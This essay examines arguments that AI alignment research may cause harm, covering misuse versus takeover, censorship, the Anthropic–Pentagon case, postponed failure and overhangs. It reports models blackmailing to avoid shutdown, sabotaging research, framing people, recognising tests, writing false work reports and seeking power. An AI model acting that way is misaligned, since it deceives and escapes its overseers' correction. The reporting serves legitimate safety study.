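These checks make the critics' argument more direct than it was for ChatGPT, because it no longer depends on guessing how investors will react. Suppose a company won't release a model until it stops misreporting its actions, and its own staff would need eight weeks to fix the fault. If an alignment researcher finds a method that takes six, the model comes out two weeks sooner. The field as a whole would speed up by less than two weeks, since other companies have their own models, but the researcher would clearly have sped up a release.

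That calculation assumes the company would have waited the full eight weeks. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but objects to a private company making it. A company that sets its own standard can lower it when a competitor pulls ahead. If OpenAI would have released the faulty model after six weeks anyway, the researcher's method would not have brought the release forward, and the public would have got a more honest model on the same day.

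## Whether an AI that obeys better is more open to misuse

A model that no longer had GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of acting without permission would do what people told it to do, and much of the remaining danger would depend on who gave the instructions. Of the complaints about alignment research, this one is the most like the worry about accurate facial recognition, because in both cases the harm comes from a system that works as intended for the wrong person. In the formula for total harm, better alignment lowers the error rate e but may raise b, the harm of a correct use, if it lets people carry out harmful plans that they couldn't carry out before.

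### Takeover or misuse

In 2023 the philosopher Simon Friederich argued that alignment could itself be dangerous. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI better than humans at practically every kind of intellectual work. He defined a completely aligned AGI as one that tries to do whatever its operators want. A few people with a monopoly on such a system might hold power "far superior to that provided by any technology today".

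Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, combine his argument with the more familiar fear of a misaligned AGI. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI with unintended goals would have a reason to gather them and might take control from humanity. If the designers align it, its controllers could seize power themselves, secretly or by manipulating whole populations into accepting them as leaders. Using an AGI to build a dictatorship requires controlling it, so preventing a takeover by the AGI seems to make this kind of misuse possible.

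Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider two objections to the fear of an AI takeover. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin doubts that an AI would gain much from extreme power, since it might do better by working directly on its goal, and trying to overthrow humanity would have drawbacks. They reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to people, and that it could seek power while also working on its goal. An AI with an unlimited goal, such as maximising pleasure, could always use more resources.

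The other objection is that training may produce different habits for different situations, rather than a single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an AGI would almost certainly be able to plan, and a planner would notice that power is useful. They add that habits can also include grabbing power, as they do in some people. They accept that an AI with limited goals, or one driven by habits, might pose less risk of takeover even if misaligned. They call the argument for takeover credible but not established.

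Both fears assume that an AGI could overpower everyone else, so a reader who doubts this has less reason to fear either outcome. But a weaker form of the misuse argument still holds, because a fraudster can do harm with a much less powerful model.

### Why the trade-off is not a matter of logic

Friederich's argument follows from his definition of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think he reaches his conclusion too quickly, because the risk of misuse depends on whose goals the system shares. If an AGI serves only a company's directors, they can use it against everyone else. But if it serves every being whose interests matter morally, there is no one outside that group for it to harm on the group's behalf.

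Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out a long conspiracy for its owner. Conversely, an owner might control an AI well enough to use it to cause one catastrophe, even if it was still likely to escape control later.

They also distinguish an AI whose goals match its owners' goals at one moment from an AI that keeps following its owners' goals as those goals change. The second kind is more useful to a would-be dictator whose plans develop over years. The first is harder to misuse in this way but may become misaligned when its owners change their minds.

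Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that, other things being equal, better alignment makes takeover less likely and misuse more likely. The size of each effect depends on the technique, on who has access to the system and on the society around it. Nobody has good estimates of the real probabilities. In an invented example, alignment research cuts the chance of a takeover from 10 to 4 per cent and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2 to 5 per cent. The total falls from 12 to 9 per cent, so the research is worthwhile if the outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of misuse rose to 10 per cent instead, the total would be 14 per cent and the research would do net harm.

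### Which techniques make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then ask how alignment techniques affect misuse in practice. The table summarises their judgements, which they call tentative.

| Technique | What it does | Who could turn it to bad ends | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and constitutional AI | Tunes a model towards answers that people, or an AI applying written principles, prefer | Anyone who can train the model further | Raises the risk |
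| Representation engineering | Changes a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest | Mostly designers, who can also make it less honest | Raises the risk |
| Robustness research | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | No direct route | May lower the risk from users |

Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more likely to give a user dangerous information. Developers also train it to be harmless, but no company has managed to stop users from getting round that training with jailbreaks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a model that was neither helpful nor honest would be much less dangerous to begin with.

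How much such models help an attacker is less certain. Two early studies found that people planning a biological attack did not do significantly better with a language model than with the internet alone, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite more recent evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that models are becoming useful for this. Tuning probably matters most for attackers with little skill, because a patient expert could presumably get some of the same abilities from the raw model.

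Designers have the most direct route to misuse. They can use the tools that gave a model good behaviour to give it bad behaviour instead, and a dictator or a malevolent company could force them to do so. Anthropic warned in its paper on constitutional AI that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". If a company publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with enough computing power and skill can retrain the model as its designers could.

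Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment research may still be worth pursuing, because a large enough fall in takeover risk could justify some extra misuse. They favour techniques that do not give people fine control over a model, and they want alignment papers to assess how bad actors might use their methods. They put more hope in governance. Slowing the race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments and making developers liable for harm would probably reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, because it lets more people misuse the model but also helps independent safety researchers and makes it harder for a few owners to concentrate power.

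### How to make a chatbot leave things out

Designers can misuse AI systems before AGI exists. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. They accept that societies disagree about which speech to restrict, so they define misuse narrowly as control of a model's answers that violates internationally recognised human rights, or that serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge it. They examine three stages at which a developer can exert this control.

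The earliest control is the choice of training text. Developers remove unwanted pages with lists of blocked sites, counts of forbidden words or classifiers trained to recognise unsuitable material. If they remove every account of a massacre, the model cannot describe it unless someone supplies the information later. This control affects what the model learns in the first place, but changing it means training a new model at great expense. Chinese companies filter out text containing politically sensitive keywords, and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Researchers have found that Western models also give censored answers when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in it has already passed through state censorship.

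Preference training, which includes RLHF, is a cheaper method. A developer can choose raters who share an ideology, or rewrite the principles that an AI rater applies. The suppressed facts may remain in the model, so a clever prompt or further training can sometimes recover them. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party.

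The easiest controls to apply work while people are using the model. A company can add hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, to every conversation, or run a separate program that blocks unwanted answers. It can change either within minutes, but neither alters what the model learned in training. Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese model called Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

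Elon Musk's chatbot Grok shows that a private owner can do this too. Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Grok soon began promoting claims of a white genocide in South Africa, apparently because of its system prompt. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led it to praise Hitler and deny the Holocaust's death toll.

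Better alignment could make manipulation more effective by making it harder to notice. Grok's outbursts made the interference obvious. With a more precise method, an owner might have shifted the model's politics without making it praise Hitler, and fewer users would have noticed.

### Would censors manage without alignment research?

Ball and Hackemann show that governments and companies already use these methods to control information. It is harder to tell how much alignment research has added to that control. Lists of forbidden words are much older than chatbots. A government can also ban a model, and Western chatbots are not available in China. The Chinese state wanted to control information before it had chatbots. Similarly, unrest rather than better software prompted its local governments to buy facial recognition.

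Chatbots pose a new problem for censors because they write answers nobody has read in advance. A keyword filter may miss criticism that uses no forbidden word, whereas preference training can teach a model to avoid the whole subject. Without such training, the Chinese authorities might have allowed far fewer chatbots. People would then have relied more on search engines and newspapers, which the state also censors. Alignment research would have left people worse off if chatbots spread the official view more persuasively than those sources do.

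Ball and Hackemann discuss a libertarian argument for stopping alignment research. On this view, jailbreaks are "freedom insurance", like the private networks people use to get around internet blocks. Hassein values the failures of facial recognition for a similar reason. Both flaws protect people only by accident, and they also help people who intend harm. A jailbreak that lets a student read about the Tiananmen Square massacre may also let someone else learn to make a bomb.

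They reject this conclusion because poorly aligned models already do harm. They cite reported suicides linked to faulty or missing alignment, and warn that models without safeguards could be easier for criminals and terrorists to use. They also expect the danger to grow as AI systems act with less supervision, and regard secure alignment as absolutely critical for AGI. Instead of a halt, they want independent audits of how companies align their models, tests that reveal suppressed information without the company's help, and enough competition for users to choose between models.

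These remedies suit democracies best. A German who suspects one chatbot of bias can ask another, but someone whose government permits only approved models cannot. Ball and Hackemann concede that public oversight fails where the state is the malicious actor. Outside tests could still document the censorship. Even in democracies, legal protection is incomplete. The US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a chatbot to censor, but Ball and Hackemann note that it might protect a private owner who manipulates one.

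### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the right to refuse

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after disagreeing about who should decide what Claude may do. A March ruling, *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, lists three ways Anthropic limits harmful uses. It trains Claude to follow human values, runs safeguards that can stop harmful activity as it happens, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024, and later had versions with different safeguards from the civilian versions.

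Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses, and it refused. In March he determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and his department ordered its removal within 180 days. Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

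Part of the Pentagon's case was that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and weights. Emil Michael, a senior official, also said an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation abroad. He said this was reason to doubt that the company would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court said the company had raised concerns about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

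On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The case depended largely on a 2018 law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control, with or without a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the government could now use the law to coerce suppliers.

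The majority's reasoning bears on who controls an aligned model. Anthropic said it had no back door or remote "kill switch" for Claude. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Gregory Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, when he said that AI would be "totally different" in three months (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). He wrote in his opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

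Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached a different result on a parallel designation under a narrower law. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim" and found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation. The appeals court, however, held that in its own case the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

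On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. The company argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings before.

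Each side feared that the other would misuse control of Claude. Anthropic did not want a government to have a model that would carry out mass surveillance of Americans whenever told to. The Pentagon did not want to depend on a model that a private company could turn against a lawful order. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that operational control belongs to the president and the military, "not a tech company". Blanche's view that elected officials should direct the armed forces is compatible with Henderson's view that a supplier may decline to serve them. The court decided only whether the exclusion was lawful.

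### Teaching a model to say no

Anthropic's managers could refuse the Pentagon's terms because they were negotiating a contract. Once a customer has a model, its developers may not see each instruction, so any refusal has to come from the model or its safeguards. Developers already train models to decline some requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a superhuman AGI with a stable goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed.

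Some doubt that developers will reliably create an AI that refuses misuse. Training may not cover some kinds of misuse, and a small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals. AI agents, which use tools and act over many steps, give attackers more opportunities than chatbots do. Customers also dislike assistants that resist instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to limit refusals.

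Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them when their goals turn out to be wrong. But anyone who can correct a model can also redirect it. If an AGI refused all retraining, no dictator could turn it to new purposes, but nobody could fix a mistake in its original goals either. If it accepts retraining from its developer, the developer controls what it will refuse to do.

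Training a model to refuse gives power to whoever trains it. The appeals court's majority treated Anthropic's influence over Claude as this kind of power. China's regulator uses the same technique when it makes companies prepare thousands of prompts that a model must decline. In Pettit's terms, even a kind developer is a doorkeeper if nobody can hold it to account.

The power is sometimes split between a developer and an independent customer, though. Someone who wants to misuse the model then needs both to cooperate, or has to get around the model's refusals. An official planning illegal surveillance would have to persuade engineers at another organisation to retrain the model, which takes time and creates witnesses. This protection disappears when the state controls the developer, as it largely does in China on political subjects. It is also weak if the customer can switch to a more compliant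 supplier, and the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic gives other suppliers a reason to comply.

Facial recognition software is less able to refuse in this way. A vendor can turn away a customer, as the head of Kairos did with the police, but the software compares two faces in the same way whether the police are looking for a kidnapper or a protester. A language model can consider the stated purpose of a request, so it can refuse some harmful orders and still be useful for legitimate ones, although a user can lie about the purpose.

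## Whether postponing failure makes it worse

A language model that refuses harmful orders may still fail some day, and it could do more harm if it has become more powerful by then. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) present as a puzzle the argument that, for this reason, safety measures that only postpone the failure make AI more dangerous. They find the conclusion highly implausible, but they think it follows from premises that are hard to give up.

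### The climber who asks for chalk

Cappelen and colleagues imagine watching a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would make her next moves safer, but she would still fall before reaching the top, and from higher up. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a later fall could kill her. They conclude that it would be irresponsible to give her the chalk.

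Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
- We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

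If all four premises are true, nobody should provide the safety measures. The second and third premises are about what happens on average, so a few exceptions do not refute them. Someone who falls off the cliff may land on spikes or on a pillow, but a higher fall does more damage on average.

The argument by Cappelen and colleagues covers only safety measures that let developers go on to build more powerful systems. They do not object to sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because a clean scalpel does not grow more dangerous over time. Maintenance checklists may have helped to make larger aircraft possible, and so deadlier crashes, but most people think the benefits of air travel outweigh that harm.

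Suppose that AI is certain to fail without a particular safety measure, and that the failure would do 2 units of harm. With the measure, AI would become more powerful before any failure, and a failure would do 10 units. If p is the chance of failure with the measure, the expected harm is 10p, so the measure reduces expected harm only if p is below 20 per cent. The table keeps the harm without the measure at 2 units and varies the harm a failure would do with it.

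| Harm of a failure with the measure | Chance of failure must fall below |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 200 | 1% |

The argument that postponing failure does harm depends mostly on the premise that failure is certain. If a measure cannot reduce the chance of failure, it does harm in every row. But if it has some chance of preventing failure for good, whether it does harm depends on how large that chance is and how much worse a late failure would be, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

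### Can safety improve faster than danger?

Optimists reject the first premise. They have to believe that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a later disaster would involve more powerful AI.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt this. They argue that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, such as a programmer who writes safety code or a switch that cuts the power. Safety also requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do great damage by acting at random. AI might help make itself safe, but if its abilities to protect and to harm grow together, the ability to harm will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the worse it will be.

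If fallible people and devices keep the yearly risk above some fixed minimum, failure becomes practically certain in the long run. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of a failure is 63 per cent within a century and more than 99 per cent within 500 years. But if the risk keeps falling, failure may never happen. If the risk starts at 10 per cent a year and halves every year, the chance that AI will ever fail is about 19 per cent, just under the threshold in the example. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to expect a minimum but do not estimate it. A minimum of one in a million a year would also make failure practically certain eventually, but it would give people alive today little reason to refuse safety measures.

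Developers can also combine several imperfect measures. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, accept that there is a limit to how reliable any technique can be. They calculate that if ten techniques fail independently, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is 10 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of something that defeats every technique would matter far more than the chance of ten independent failures.

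Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and tentatively concluded that they share many weaknesses. Several could fail if a company won't accept a weaker product in exchange for safety, or if capabilities jump suddenly. The essay *Returning to ARC* argues that methods for preventing malicious behaviour may all break down once people cannot recognise it even when someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. These shared weaknesses make the climber argument more plausible, but they don't make failure certain.

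Rory Svarc, replying to a related paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, argued that they had not shown that extremely powerful AI systems would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. They answered by restating their doubts about alignment, including the worry that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

### What happens after the first fall

Someone who accepts that AI will fail can still try to reduce the resulting harm, which Cappelen and colleagues call mitigation. They don't object to ordinary examples, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they expect mitigation to do little against a very powerful system, because undoing damage is harder than causing it, and some damage, such as death, can't be undone. For example, anyone can make a ripple in a pond with a rock, but cancelling the ripple takes very fine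 control.

They also warn that mitigation could do harm by making the date of failure less predictable, even if the average date stays the same. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before AI fails. A failure in year five does 25 units of damage. If failure is instead equally likely in year two and year eight, the average date is still year five, but the average damage rises to 34, because failing three years later adds more damage than failing three years earlier avoids.

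They make one large concession, that climbing with handles fixed to the rock face might be a great idea. The handles would let the climber get higher, but she could also grab one as she fell, so the higher fall could do less damage. Some alignment methods may work the same way. Training that makes a model less willing to hurt people could make a failure less likely and also limit what the model does if its safeguards fail.

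Other replies are about the harm that follows the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously still save the village. The size of the first disaster is therefore a poor guide to the total harm.

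They agree about the terrorist but think AI is different. The later catastrophes might not happen, since a superintelligent AI might ignore people as people ignore ants. The destruction of the village might also lead the town to protect itself. And preventing small accidents could bring a catastrophe forward, because AI that seems safe attracts money. Critics of RLHF say it had this effect.

Unlike the climber, who stops when she falls, a company whose AI fails may repair it and carry on. If the early failure in the earlier example does 2 units of harm and the developers still go on to a later one that does 10, the total is 12, compared with 10 from a single late failure. Failing early is better only if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of preventing the later failure. Small failures may not slow developers much, since OpenAI paused the training of new models for only two weeks after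 the Hugging Face break-in. A failure that killed 10,000 people would presumably provoke a far stronger reaction.

One could also argue that a serious fall teaches the climber more than a slight one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This does not follow if the lessons of one fall make the next climb safer. Others may accept the risk because AI could cure diseases or solve other major problems before it fails. In the example, 1 unit of such benefits would make the safety measure worthwhile at any chance of failure below 30 per cent, rather than below 20. Cappelen and colleagues consider this a dangerous gamble, because an AI able to cure diseases could also produce a new one.

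In a forum discussion of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, readers asked whether it assumed its conclusion and complained that it overlooked a pause in development, the measure many campaigners want most. The third premise is false for a successful pause, which stops AI from becoming more powerful. The argument therefore applies only to safety work that keeps development going, most obviously RLHF.

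### Faults that good behaviour hides

RLHF rewards answers that look good to people, so it may remove the visible signs of a fault without removing the fault. Developers would then see nothing wrong and build a more capable model with the same fault, which could do more harm if it failed.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a similar worry about models that are not aligned but behave well enough for companies to deploy. He thinks building a powerful AI that never seeks power in unintended ways could be much harder than building one that would do so in some situations but still looks attractive to use. A company might release such a model in good faith after it passed every test. If the model understood that bad behaviour would lead to retraining, it would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

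In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano responds to the charge that RLHF "covers up problems". He accepts that some outputs look fine but are bad. But he argues that researchers who want to see the faults can still train a model without RLHF, or train one with a weak judge and use a stronger judge to check whether the model has learned to fool the weak one. He thinks RLHF makes such experiments more realistic, because misleading an overseer is one of the faults researchers most want to study.

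He also doubts that visible faults would force companies to find deeper solutions. Without RLHF, he expects they would try many other superficial fixes first, or simply adopt RLHF later. This is a good answer to the claim that RLHF prevents researchers from studying hidden faults, but a weaker answer to Carlsmith's worry about what a company will do when its tests find nothing wrong.

### How deep alignment training goes

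Researchers can test part of this worry by checking whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike those in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of the models' training in harmless behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats in which they could not use tools to act. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction about dangerous AI.

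The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and tested it in three scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved on average. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads.

| Extra training | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar traps | 30 million tokens | 15% |
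| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect unless they included good reasons for it. The best evidence of deeper learning comes from the advice data, in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the model had no practice at resisting traps itself. The model trained on this data also did better on a broader audit than models trained on the traps.

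Kutasov and colleagues call training on the traps risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic had used such training on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but the model still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations very different from its training. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, which is another reason to distrust its good scores.

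Sonnet 4.5 is thus a real case of a released model that looked safer on some tests than it was. Anthropic discovered the problem and changed its training, which supports Christiano's view that researchers can study hidden faults. But a more capable model might hide its faults better.

Tools that examine a model's internal activity may help. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe such activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the words must contain much of the original information. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

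Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI partway through its development. The effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests. The companies used different models and documents, so both results may be correct. But a developer cannot yet assume that a method that works on one model will work on the next.

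Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also warns that hidden faults may become harder to find because models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Readable reasoning, one of the benefits Marks hoped to credit to alignment research, may be shrinking.

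Researchers disagree about how well aligned today's models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) thinks most are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents that write convincing reports of work they have not done, occasionally fooling a reviewer told to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Chen and colleagues' agents found fixes that carried over to new tests and larger models, but those fixes addressed faults that public tests already measure.

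Alignment training can therefore do more than postpone failure, because some of it improves behaviour in situations it did not cover. Nobody has shown that these improvements will last in much more powerful models. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and say the company's audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

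### Does holding back store up a sudden jump?

The climber argument favours an early failure over a late one. Christiano raises a different concern, that holding back useful work now could make AI progress more abrupt later. He argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, meaning unused potential for progress that builds up during a delay. People would have underestimated language models for longer, then invested rapidly once they realised it. He would rather see AI become powerful enough to transform society when training a model costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because lower spending leaves more room for a sudden increase.

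He expects most of the effective safety work to happen in the last stage of development, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. So he would value slower progress at that stage more than a few extra years with weak models.

In an invented example, AI becomes dangerous after 60 steps of progress, and developers normally make ten steps a year, so they get there in six years. If researchers withhold a useful method, progress falls to five steps a year for two years. It then rises to 12.5 steps a year for two years as developers catch up, and returns to ten. Dangerous AI now arrives half a year later, after six and a half years, but society has had to cope with two years of progress 25 per cent faster than normal. If developers caught up completely, dangerous AI would arrive no later than if the method had never been withheld.

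In *What just happened?*, Ngo replies that progress takes time, so work done earlier usually lets people do more later. He points out that Christiano himself expects AI to speed up AI research gradually, so early gains should compound. An overhang argument needs something else, such as a shortage of chips, to limit progress later. Ngo complains that safety researchers kept finding reasons to advance each thing that might have limited progress, including algorithms, investment and public awareness, while assuming that something else would limit it.

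Defenders of the argument relied most on hardware as the limit. Ngo thinks this looks weak now that the fund Situational Awareness has invested $400 million to disrupt a bottleneck in chip production. He also recalls Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, arguing that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have increased the supply of computing power.

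Ngo's last objection concerns a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own software without needing more chips. Several safety researchers, including Christiano, now take this possibility seriously. If it is realistic, a shortage of hardware would not slow AI down, and early work on algorithms would have brought the danger closer. Ngo does not expect this to happen, but he argues that people who do can no longer defend their earlier work by saying that hardware would limit progress later.

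Marks agrees with Ngo here, though he defends much of Christiano's other reasoning. He says the overhang arguments "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect" and credits Ngo's point about software. His own defence of alignment research does not depend on overhangs.

A narrower version of Christiano's argument still holds. If models keep growing while nobody makes them easy to use, a gap can open between what they can do and what the public knows they can do. ChatGPT suddenly closed such a gap, and the rush of investment that followed resembles the jump Christiano feared. But closing the gap earlier would have slowed later progress only if investors had soon run out of money or useful things to buy. The huge growth in AI spending since then suggests they would not have.

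### When errors are many and small

The climber argument hardly applies to facial recognition. A false match harms one person at a time, which is far from an event that kills 10,000, and the software has been making such errors for years. Making them less common does not lead to one large failure later.

If people trust the software more as its errors become rarer, each error could do more harm. In the formula for total harm, the harm of an error (a) would then rise as the error rate (e) fell. If an algorithm made 100 errors instead of 500, but detectives and judges stopped questioning its matches and each error did more than five times as much harm, innocent people would be worse off. Robert Williams's arrest shows how much a detective can already rely on a weak match. Rules that require independent evidence would limit this danger and remain useful even with a very accurate algorithm.

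Hidden faults are a more familiar problem in facial recognition, where audits of commercial products have exposed them. A vendor preparing for a known test could improve its score without making police searches much safer, just as training Claude on traps improved its behaviour mainly in similar traps. Auditors can look for such faults by testing other groups and worse photographs, without worrying that the software performs well only because it has recognised the test.

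Facial recognition could also have an overhang. Governments and companies can keep collecting photographs and installing cameras while the software is poor. When a better algorithm arrives, they can apply it to all the photographs and cameras at once. Refusing to work on accuracy would delay that algorithm, but surveillance might then expand more suddenly, unless legislators used the delay to limit the databases and cameras.

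## Whether fixing flaws weakens the case for a ban

Wrongful arrests and bad test results have helped campaigners persuade cities to restrict facial recognition. If engineers eliminate the errors, the campaigners may lose supporters who objected only to the errors. Some people who want to pause AI development similarly worry that if alignment research makes chatbots misbehave less in public, voters will have fewer reminders that developers cannot fully control their systems.

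### The warning about arguing from bias

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, wants limits on facial recognition. But in *The Troubling Future for Facial Recognition Software* (Communications of the ACM, 2022), he warned that "we risk shooting ourselves in the foot" by giving bias as the reason for them. People are also biased in recognising faces, so software could be fairer than a police officer without being perfect. Walsh thought developers might well achieve this one day. He argued that government agencies would then be "morally obliged" to use the software, because it would make fewer mistakes than their staff.

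Walsh pointed to other harms that greater accuracy does not fix, such as threats to privacy and the right to protest. In 2018, Chinese police used facial recognition to find a wanted person among 60,000 people at a concert, which no human observer could have done. A campaigner whose only complaint was bias would have no objection to that search.

The claim about moral obligation is too strong, even on Walsh's own view. If software threatens people's freedom to protest, an agency may have good reason not to use it, however few mistakes it makes. Campaigners can also use both arguments. When San Francisco voted for its ban in 2019, the digital rights group EFF complained that face recognition was more likely to misidentify women and people of colour, then added that even if this were fixed, the technology could soon track people in real time. The objection to tracking still applies once the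 errors are fixed, but some of the people EFF persuaded may have paid attention only to the errors.

Events in Britain partly support Walsh's argument. A court ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had not checked its software for bias, and the force resumed using the cameras after a favourable test and a new policy. The Home Office's claim in November 2026 that its new algorithm is "without bias" is also a complete answer to critics who objected only to bias.

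### What the bans rest on

San Francisco's ban on city use of facial recognition stemmed partly from an error by a different technology, a licence-plate reader. According to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019), the reader wrongly identified Denise Green's car as stolen in 2014, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city later spent $500,000 settling lawsuits, and the false arrest led it to re-examine its surveillance policy.

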